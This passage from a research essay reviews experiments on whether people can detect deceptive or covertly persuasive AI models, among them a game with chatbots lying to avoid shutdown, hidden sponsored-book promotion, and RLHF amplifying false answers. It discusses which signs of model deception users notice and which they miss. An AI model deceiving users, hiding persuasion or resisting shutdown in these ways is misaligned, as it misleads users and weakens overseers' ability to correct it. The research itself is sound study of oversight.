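Other colonoscopy studies are more reassuring but no more conclusive. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed this result, but Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve anyway over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had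 trained with AI later did better in their own procedures, but it included only six doctors.

Research on pilots gives clearer evidence that a mental skill can fade through disuse. Trattner reports that Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that pilots in automated cockpits had become worse at flying skills they rarely practised, particularly mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. But pilots had once learned these skills to a professional standard, which few people ever do with detecting deception, even to a lower one.

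### What surveys and brain recordings add

Much of the public concern is based on weaker evidence. Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI more also offloaded more of their thinking and had lower critical-thinking scores. People who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish this from harm caused by AI. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, office workers reported making less effort to think critically when they used AI. Their reports may be accurate, but offloading work to AI doesn't show that they became less able to do it themselves.

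Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), by Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, the study followed 54 adults through three 20-minute sessions and measured brain activity during the task. One would expect less activity while a model is doing the writing. Jolakoski and colleagues say it remains an open question whether there is lasting decline.

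### Does offloading weaken oversight or leave more time for it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI use erodes oversight because it gives people fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other views and build knowledge. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an AI agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed automated tests. In *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard complain that AI safety researchers have neglected the problem. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found none about deskilling. This supports their complaint but doesn't show how large the harm is.

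The usual reply is that a tool can free people for work that matters more, such as checking a report's sources instead of drafting it. Contractor and Reyes give this some support. In their study, students with AI spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time writing and 4.4 points more reading and searching for information. Expertise may also help people benefit, since Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

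This reply shows that offloading need not harm judgement, but it does not show that people usually spend the time they save on checking. The students were reading to learn about a topic, and nobody measured whether they verified what the AI told them. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, most people with AI simply asked it for answers. Overseers who must approve many actions under time pressure seem more likely to behave like these people than like the students, although no experiment has tested this directly.

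Although people working with AI often outperform people working alone, a loss of unaided judgement could weaken oversight even if the AI were always available. A person who wants to know whether a model is misleading them can't settle the question by asking the same model. They need their own judgement or an independent source, which might be a second model. For arithmetic, by contrast, it is reasonable to think that unaided ability matters little if people always have the tool.

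### How far the results apply to detecting deception

Liu and colleagues' results are most useful here as a warning that people used to instant answers may not bother to check a suspicious one. Checking takes effort, because a person has to open the source, compare dates or repeat a calculation. The results don't suggest that people would be worse at recognising a deception once they looked. It is also uncertain how well persistence in solving fractions for a few dollars predicts persistence in a safety review.

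Shen and Tamkin's results apply more narrowly, to people judging a model's claims about a subject they are still learning. A developer can spot a false account of a bug without knowing anything about lying, but only if they know the library. If AI leaves more people without this kind of knowledge, they will miss more deceptions even if their general ability to judge honesty hasn't changed.

The colonoscopy studies resemble oversight in that doctors search for something most patients don't have and may never hear about what they missed. But unlike a growth in the bowel, a deceptive speaker can adapt to whoever is listening. The doctors' task was also visual, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning from text.

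People who use chatbots every day catch some of the chatbots' mistakes, and may learn from this when to be suspicious. All of these studies leave out this possible benefit. GPT-5 had the correct solutions to Liu and colleagues' fraction problems, and Rani and colleagues used only items that GPT-4o had judged correctly, so participants in those experiments had little or no chance to catch the AI in a mistake, let alone a deception. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to heavy or light chatbot use and compared how well they can tell that a model is deceiving them.

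## Whether people can tell that an AI is deceiving them

Premise 4, that oversight depends on skill at detecting deception, assumes that a skill learned on people also works on machines. Only a few experiments have tested this. In the most direct one, people were about as bad at spotting a deceptive model as they are at spotting human liars. Other experiments suggest that people resist a model's falsehoods better when they know the subject or learn whether its earlier answers were right.

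### What might give a model away

Human liars may give themselves away because they fear being caught, have to think harder, have no real memory to draw on, or have a motive that the listener knows about. Each has some counterpart in a language model, but the text a user reads shows little sign of them.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may therefore have something that works a little like fear, but it might not show in the model's wording. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for signs of emotion in the wording of 12 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, across 150 games of Werewolf played in Chinese. In this game, a few secret "wolves" try to avoid suspicion while the villagers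 try to identify them. Wolves used more words that intensify emotion, but almost all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Human raters found the wolves slightly more emotional, by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 3, and more inclined to over-explain, by 0.42. Wolves also used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty, so neither is a simple warning sign. Cui and colleagues did not check which statements were false, so these are signs of playing a wolf, which may differ from signs of lying.

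Mental effort has a closer counterpart in AI, because many models write out reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) told three models to play a truth-teller or a liar on 210 multiple-choice questions. When lying, Gemma-4-e4b wrote about 1.1 times as much reasoning as when telling the truth, GPT-OSS-120B twice as much and Qwen-3.5-9b three times as much. Part of the increase may come from working out an unusual role, since the models wrote at least about as much when told to answer without regard for truth. The answer itself was a single letter, so it gave no sign of how much reasoning had preceded it. *Rift* (2026) found that lies left a signature in the internal activity of two small models, Qwen-7B and Phi-3, even when the models were told to make the lies sound natural.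 Developers can measure reasoning length and internal activity, but someone reading a chatbot's reply can't see either.

Inconsistency is a more promising sign of deception. A model has the earlier conversation available when it writes each reply, so it is less likely than a person to forget what it made up, but its false claims can still conflict with other facts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that struggled to keep its case coherent when assigned to defend a wrong answer. Checking an answer against independent evidence should work as well on a model as on a person.

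It is harder to use a speaker's motives to judge their honesty when the speaker is an AI. Buyers know that a car dealer wants to sell them a car, but chatbot users usually can't see what instructions a company has given the model or what its training rewarded.

Familiar signs of honesty in human writing may also mislead people judging a model. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and Llama 3.3, a Meta model, to rewrite short personal stories to fool software trained to tell true stories from invented ones. Llama made invented stories pass as true 91% of the time, compared with 53% for people. People made true stories pass as invented 52% of the time, compared with only 4% for Llama. People evidently know something about how human lies read, while Llama's rewriting tends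 to remove signs of lying whether or not the story is true. Human readers might have judged the stories differently from the software.

### RogueAI: choosing between two chatbots

The most direct test of whether people can detect a deceptive model is a detective game. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) ran the game for three days on a shared computer at an Italian science festival. Players read a short case, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's own account, and asked two chatbots up to four questions each about it. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and had instructions to persuade the player not to shut them down. One had to tell the truth, while the other was guilty and was allowed to lie. The player then chose which to shut down.

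Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. That is about 2.7 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so they probably detected something. Allowing for sampling error, their true success rate is likely between about 52% and 61%.

This looks slightly better than the 54% for human liars, but choosing between two speakers is easier than judging one, because the judge can compare them. The usual formula for sensitivity in a choice of this kind allows for that:

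d′ = √2 × z(0.566) = 1.41 × 0.167 = 0.24

Bond and DePaulo's average for human liars was also 0.24. The match is partly luck, given the margin of error and the very different tasks, but it doesn't suggest that people are much worse at judging a machine than at judging a stranger on video.

Asking more questions didn't help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. In about two-thirds of games, players asked both chatbots much the same questions, but this made no clear difference. Players who accused a chatbot directly were right less often than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gives the chatbot a chance to produce a convincing denial. The gap is about 1.9 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

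The two chatbots did write differently.

| Average per answer | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedging expressions, such as "perhaps" | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Questions back to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on these four features, and it identified the deceptive chatbot 75.6% of the time. Always choosing the chatbot that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time, which is not reliably better than the players' 56.6%. The researchers conclude that the deceptive chatbot had a consistent style that players failed to exploit.

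That conclusion needs qualifying because the deceptive chatbot's style was partly scripted. In the email case, its instructions were to "divert without giving a direct answer" if the player asked how it had sent the message, and the other two cases had similar instructions. Replying with a question, which was the classifier's strongest clue, is an obvious way to divert. Candussio and colleagues tested the classifier on games it had not been trained on, which guards against simple memorising, but those games used the same model and the same three cases. They also chose the features after the games. A classifier trained on GPT-4.1 with these instructions might fail on a model that deceives by giving long, confident answers.

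Players also had much less evidence than the classifier. In a typical game they asked five or six questions and so saw about three answers from each chatbot. The deceptive chatbot would have asked about one question back per game, and the truthful one about one every three games. The classifier could learn from hundreds of games that this difference mattered, but a new player had no way to know.

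Nobody recorded the players' ages or experience with chatbots, and some people may have played more than once. The deceptive chatbot was allowed to lie but didn't have to, so players were identifying a role and may sometimes have faced no lie. Players did worse than chance (46.7%) in the case where a villain impersonated a superhero, but the differences between the cases were not statistically significant. Most importantly for oversight, the cases were fictional, so players could not check claims against evidence by looking up a server log or phoning a witness, and such checks work best on human liars. Players were also told that exactly one chatbot was deceptive, a warning that ordinary users never get.

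### When nobody mentions deception

People who have no reason to suspect a model mostly fail to notice that it is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. In some groups, the chatbot had instructions to promote these books while appearing to give ordinary advice, which is deception by omission.

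When the chatbot promoted sponsored books openly enough to leave traces, 22.3% of people later said they had noticed bias. When it was also instructed to hide the promotion, 14.6% did. Judging from the other reported figures, about 10% noticed bias when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, so concealed promotion raised that share by only about five percentage points.

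People who noticed the bias could usually tell which books the chatbot had favoured, with 80% accuracy for the more open promotion and 68% for the concealed kind. People therefore failed mainly because they never asked themselves whether the advice was biased, as Levine's truth-default theory would predict. A warning and a "Sponsored" label helped, but not enough. People who got both averaged 35.1% on a score that combined noticing bias with naming the right books, compared with 17.9% for those who got neither.

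Using the same chatbot for longer does not make covert influence obvious either. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. These participants later rated the chatbot as trying harder to persuade them than those with an ordinary chatbot did, but only by 0.13 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen person from the first group would be more suspicious than a randomly chosen person from the second about 54% of the time.

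That faint suspicion is still informative, because the covert arguments came up in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the people concerned never saw one. A company that tracked average ratings might notice a change that hardly any individual user could be confident of. Both studies measured whether people noticed hidden persuasion, which is close to detecting deception, but neither asked them to judge whether a particular answer was honest.

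### Mistaken or deceptive?

People who discover that a model is wrong may still not know whether it is deceiving them. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 123 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

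Students noticed when the model was unreliable. They rated how often it was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the always-wrong version an average of 5.6 and the always-right version 3.0. But when asked to explain its false statements, they rated honest error (5.7) about as likely as an instruction to mislead (5.9). The instruction was the true explanation, but students could not easily have learned that from the conversation. The consent form had also warned them that the study involved some deception, so people outside a laboratory might be even less likely to suspect an instruction to mislead.

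Without the correct answers, students did not learn to distrust the model. In a second experiment with 128 students, the always-wrong model persuaded them of its answer to the fifth question 89% of the time, and the always-right model did so 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues had expected students to notice indirect signs of unreliability over four conversations.

A third experiment, with 420 students, found the same pattern when the researchers randomly assigned who received feedback. It also showed that feedback can backfire. On the fifth question, which the student had originally answered correctly and with great confidence, the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations with the model and received feedback, 21% gave up their correct answer if the model had been wrong four times before, but 67% did so if it had been right four times. Feedback had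 taught them how reliable the model had been. That is usually useful to know, but a strategically deceptive model could exploit it by being accurate until a deception mattered.

Students' existing knowledge gave them some protection. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, which was about a question they felt sure of, the model changed the minds of 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, it was as persuasive when wrong as when right. This is evidence about recognising false claims rather than dishonesty, but it supports the view that knowing the subject matters more than reading the speaker.

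True but misleading answers are probably even harder to detect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) notes that annotators without linguistic expertise struggle to consistently identify "weasel words", vague qualifiers that let a claim sound stronger than it is. In a follow-up with 300 people, most agreed with an AI judge's verdicts on such language, but they had first read its reasons, which may have swayed them.

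### Recognising machine-written text

Many more experiments have tested whether people can tell if a machine wrote something, and most people can't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions with 50–52% accuracy, and others in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), by Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 1,054 people gave news articles by six models almost the same scores as articles by humans. In *TURING* (2026), by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 214 people did somewhat better, with about 59% accuracy across ten kinds of text, while two automated tools reached 88%.

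Professional knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to help much. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reports that running coaches often could not tell whether a chatbot had written a training plan, and that university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones.

People who often write with language models are an exception. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge whether magazine and newspaper articles were written by a human or a model. The four who rarely or never used models for writing caught 56.7% of the articles by GPT-4o but also wrongly suspected 51.7% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. The five who often used models for writing or editing caught 92.7% and wrongly suspected 4%, a d′ of about 3.2. The majority verdict of these five was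 wrong on one of 300 articles, a set that also included work by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro.

The frequent users received no training or feedback during the study. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and sentence structure in 36%. They also noticed quotations that all sounded alike and vaguely optimistic endings. The other participants tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI writing, and they were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

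### Is a new skill replacing an old one?

Russell and colleagues' results suggest that people can learn to recognise machine-written text from ordinary use of AI, an important counterexample to the idea that AI only erodes judgement. Frequent users are well placed to learn because they know the model wrote the text they requested, so every request gives them a correctly labelled example. The features of machine-written text are also much stronger and more consistent than any known cue to human lying.

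The five judges in Russell and colleagues' study are too few to show how common the skill is. The researchers found one excellent judge among their first five recruits, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. These five may have been good judges of prose before they ever used a chatbot, and nobody tested them beforehand. In Kalashnikova and colleagues' study, people barely improved as they judged more texts. None of these studies shows an older skill declining at the same time, so they can't show one replacing the other.

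The new skill also goes out of date. One of the five experts caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles after a model had paraphrased them, but only 17% of o1-pro's, and none when o1-pro was told to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. This expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The experts' majority vote was still correct because the others relied on different clues.

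Skill at recognising machine-written text does not help chatbot users detect deception, because they already know that a machine wrote the answer. In RogueAI, GPT-4.1 wrote every reply from both chatbots, so a player who could only recognise machine-written text, even perfectly, would have been right half the time. Words such as "testament" may be as common in a model's honest answers as in its deceptive ones. Russell and colleagues did not study whether the articles were accurate, because their experts seldom seemed to use accuracy as a clue.

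An attentive user might learn a particular model's deceptive style, as the RogueAI classifier did. The Werewolf games offer a little support for this. After seeing a few labelled examples, five language models could tell wolves from villagers 61–70% of the time from single statements. But such cues may not last or carry over to other settings. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that models that detected deceptive writing well in other collections fell almost to chance on texts labelled by whether the writers believed what they were arguing. Their earlier success had apparently relied on peculiarities of each collection.

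Users would also need to find out which answers had been deceptive, and they seldom do. Players of RogueAI do find out, and can reread the whole conversation after each game. Candussio and colleagues did not report whether anyone improved with repeated play. Testing the same people over many games, and then with a different model not instructed to divert, would show whether they were learning to detect deception or only the habits of GPT-4.1.

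## How persuasive AI changes the task for ordinary users

Players of RogueAI only had to say which chatbot was deceptive, but ordinary users also have to decide what to believe and do. A model can influence both decisions, whether or not users suspect it of deception. According to premise 5, models are growing more persuasive, so people need more skill at detecting deception. The evidence supports the first claim, but the second follows only in part, because resisting persuasion is different from detecting deception.

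People can distrust a model and still accept its answers. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who had learned that the model was wrong four times in a row still adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time. They had felt unsure about that question, so some would have switched anyway, but the researchers estimated that chance alone would produce a rate of about 40%.

People can also resist a falsehood without judging anyone's honesty. Someone who knows that the Amazon is the longest river in South America will reject any other answer, whoever suggests it. Someone who trusts a model may end up better informed, because models can also persuade people of true things. Comparing how people respond to honest and dishonest advice is therefore more useful than looking only at persuasion's success rate, such as the 65% figure for Gemini 3 Flash.

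### A quiz with honest and dishonest advisers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared how well an AI and humans persuade people. (This is not the Liu team that tested persistence with fractions.) In February 2025 they gave 888 Americans a quiz of ten two-choice questions. 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 354 chatted with another person. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their adviser might be a human or an AI, and that the advice might not help. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human advisers earned a bonus of £10, twice the basic fee.

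| Adviser | Followed honest advice | Followed dishonest advice | Accuracy after honest advice | Accuracy after dishonest advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Compared with that baseline, honest advice from Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and dishonest advice lowered it by 15.1. Honest human advisers raised accuracy by 7.8 points, and dishonest ones lowered it by the same amount. The 45.7% figure overstates the effect of Claude's deception, because people working alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time.

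The formula for sensitivity helps to show what Claude changed. Here it compares the share of honest advice that people followed with the share of dishonest advice:

Claude: z(0.886) − z(0.457) = 1.31

Human advisers: z(0.851) − z(0.354) = 1.42

People separated Claude's honest advice from its dishonest advice almost as well as they did a human's. The main difference was that they followed Claude's advice more readily, whether it was honest or not. Scores for telling the two apart also depend heavily on general knowledge. Someone with no adviser would score about 1.06 by the same formula just by getting 70% of the answers right. Nobody asked the quiz takers whether their adviser was being honest, so the experiment measured resistance to false advice rather than deception detection.

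Recognising that they were talking to an AI did not protect people. Of those who chatted with Claude, 91% identified it as an AI. People with a human adviser were about evenly split on whether their adviser was an AI, and their belief made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice.

In a follow-up, 374 people took a similar quiz with advice from the AI model DeepSeek v3, and 185 worked alone. Those working alone were right 75.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% for people given honest advice and 57.8% for people given dishonest advice. On question types used in both experiments, people followed dishonest advice 34.7% of the time when it came from DeepSeek and 28.2% of the time when it came from the human advisers in the earlier experiment. For honest advice, the difference between DeepSeek and the human advisers was small enough to be due to chance. This comparison is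 weaker than the first because it draws on two separate experiments.

### Catching the model out

On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but they followed it about one point less often with each later question. Nearly all of this decline was in dishonest advice, which people followed 1.58 points less often with each question, or about 14 points less often by the end. The decline for honest advice was 0.45 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek's influence followed the same pattern, while human advisers' influence did not decline.

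Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' repetitive phrasing may have put people off, but that would presumably have made them discount honest advice as well. It seems more likely that people learned from questions they could answer themselves, since they didn't see the correct answers until the quiz was over. When Claude argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one, overall compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% afterwards. It barely changed after similar experiences with a human adviser. This analysis was exploratory, and people who stay confident may simply know more, but that should have been equally true of people with human advisers.

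Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that students did not learn to distrust a model without seeing the correct answers. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues asked easier questions, such as who painted *The Scream*. For 12 of their 54 questions, more than 90% of people working alone answered correctly. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people got right only about half the time, then had students discuss ones they felt sure about. In half of these cases, the student's confident answer was wrong. Students who are confident in a wrong answer have little chance of noticing when the model is misleading them.

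People can learn from feedback within a few minutes, and they can supply that feedback themselves, but only on subjects they know. This gives premise 1 some support. But they learn how far to trust one particular adviser, which may not help them judge another.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The conversations shifted their agreement with a policy by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no such conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

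| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts what will persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

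The last result is surprising, given how much people worry about personally tailored manipulation. The amount of information the model provided mattered more. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. That version's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points and produce about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

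The false claims do not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model, to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but it became no more persuasive. Falsehoods may therefore be a by-product of making many claims. This is a problem for users who hope to protect themselves by spotting a liar, because there may be no plan to lie. A model that misstates facts while arguing a case can still deceive people in the broad sense, and users may have to check each claim to find out.

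Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured how many people changed sides on two American policy questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 20.3% of people when told to use facts and 17.4% when simply told to persuade, a small difference given the margin of error. The instruction to use facts roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4% to 11.0%. Making many claims may be one of several ways to persuade people.

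### AI against expert persuaders

The newest measurements come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they paired 6,923 people with either human persuaders or AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or a model. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on British policies, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the models moved them.

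| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters trained for about eight hours by practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait about 90 seconds before replying, as the debaters did. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

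In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues had linked Claude's success partly to emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "completely". The newer models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still outperformed them. A user who had learned to distrust an overconfident tone would have relied on a cue that no longer worked.

The 2026 study also came close to measuring how well people detect deception. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The test is imperfect, because a persuader can be wrong without lying and the ratings covered whole conversations instead of particular claims. Still, a sense of being lied to would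 have given participants very little protection against inaccurate claims.

### Two ways the gap can widen

AI deception can become harder for users to detect because models become more persuasive or because users' own skill declines. Researchers have measured a change only in the models' persuasiveness.

The best evidence is the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to one or the other in the same experiment. The later version, released about seven months after the first, was 3.5 points more persuasive. Comparisons with campaign advertising also suggest that models have become more persuasive. An earlier study, which shared several researchers with Chen and colleagues' study, found Claude 3.5 about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In the newer study, four models from 2025 raised support for an immigration policy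 by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate.

It is less clear how much persuasiveness has grown since early 2025. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points in the first Hackenburg study, and the models in the second study moved them by about 13. But the second study covered different issues, and its models were always told to use facts when discussing policy, so the figures could reflect a modest rise or none.

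No comparable measurements exist for human skill, but the quiz results show how far it would have to decline to do as much harm as a more persuasive adviser. People followed dishonest advice 35.4% of the time when it came from a human and 45.7% of the time when it came from Claude. If their general readiness to follow advice stayed the same, their sensitivity would have to fall from 1.42 to about 0.88, a loss of more than a third, for a human to mislead them as often as Claude did. Switching from a human adviser to Claude, a 2024 model, produced the same increase with hardly any change in sensitivity.

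The calculation is rough, since the scores reflect general knowledge as well as judgement. But it shows that users can be in more danger than before even if they have lost no skill. More persuasive AI need not be harmful, since Claude's honest advice raised accuracy more than a human's did. People need more skill only to the extent that models use their persuasiveness to promote falsehoods.

The two causes could also reinforce each other. Quiz takers noticed when Claude misled them on questions they could answer. If reliance on AI leaves people knowing less about a subject, persuasive models will therefore have more opportunities to mislead them.

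### Will models become far more persuasive?

Those who expect large gains can point out that making a model more persuasive takes few resources. The 2025 Hackenburg study used a second model to choose the replies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Human ability also does not seem to limit how persuasive AI can become. In the first two experiments of the 2026 study, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

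There are also reasons to expect diminishing returns. Each gain of 1.6 points from scale requires ten times as much computing power as the one before. Extra claims probably help less and less. A rise from 12 to 37 claims per conversation accompanied a gain of about 4 points, but tripling again would mean more than 100 claims in about 15 minutes, and few people would take them in. Hackenburg and colleagues add that there may be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, and that people may not choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot unless they are paid.

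These points suggest that models will get steadily better at persuading people by argument in a single conversation, and that a sudden leap is less likely. They do less to address a second worry, which is more about trust than eloquence. An assistant might give a politician good advice for months, summarise her messages and choose which reports she reads. It could then convince her that a colleague was disloyal without arguing better than anyone else, because she would trust it and it could select the evidence she saw. Politicians already depend on human experts with their own biases, and democracies have survived. That is reassuring while she can still follow the reasoning and ask other people, but less so if every source she consults relies on the same assistant.

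### Months with the same model

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, whereas many people use the same chatbot every day. The effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 Hackenburg study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the newer models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

A regular user might hear the same argument again before its effect has worn off. Suppose she has one conversation a month, each shifts her view by 10 points, and 40% of any shift remains a month later. Eventually, she will be about 17 points from her original view after each conversation and about 7 points from it just before the next. This is likely an overestimate, since familiar arguments would probably move her less each time. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects add up this way. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment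 found little effect on political views, but covert arguments were rare in it.

Long use could also teach people to be wary, but they have fewer chances to learn this when deception is rare. People in the quiz learned to discount Claude's dishonest advice, but about half of the advice they saw was dishonest. Suppose a model gives a user 1,000 answers over three months, of which 10 are deceptive, and she knows the truth in one case out of ten. She would confirm about 99 honest answers and catch about one deceptive one. She could then reasonably trust the model, and would have no defence against the other nine deceptions.

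Many users would trust an AI highly from the start. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people followed a model's advice 83% of the time and a human's 65% of the time. In the earlier experiments, students tended to trust the model from the first conversation. Outside a laboratory, evidence that would weaken this trust often arrives slowly or is ambiguous. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and fails to get a job can't easily tell whether the advice was to blame.

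A chatbot's record of accurate answers is an especially poor guide if its deception is confined to one subject. The chatbots that secretly promoted sponsored books could have been reliable about recipes and spreadsheets. A user who had confirmed 99 such answers would have learned almost nothing about whether to trust a book recommendation that earned the company money.

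## Human raters whose judgements train models

If a rater believes a false answer, more people can be misled than if a user does, because training can lead a model to repeat the answer to all its users. Premise 4 would therefore matter most for raters, provided that their work depends on detecting deception.

### How a mistake becomes a habit

Suppose someone asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model writes two answers. One describes the evidence as unclear, and the other cites a reassuring study that doesn't exist.

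1. A rater who doesn't know that the study is invented prefers the second answer.
2. The developer trains a reward model on this preference and many thousands of others. The reward model can't look up the study either, so it learns which features of the text went with approval, such as a confident tone and a citation.
3. The developer trains the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Confident answers with citations become more common, including on subjects that no rater ever saw.

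The third step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Developers widely use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, to turn preferences into scores. It assumes that the share of raters who prefer the false answer, q, depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores:

score of false answer − score of honest answer = ln(q / (1 − q))

The gap is about −0.20 if 45% of raters prefer the false answer and about +0.20 if 55% do. Both gaps are small, but training favours whichever answer scores higher, which is the true one in the first case and the false one in the second.

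Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse where such training ends up in an idealised case. When there are only two possible answers, their formula becomes:

odds of the false answer after training = odds before training × (q / (1 − q))^β

Here β measures how hard the developer trains towards high scores. The table assumes that the model at first gave the two answers equally often.

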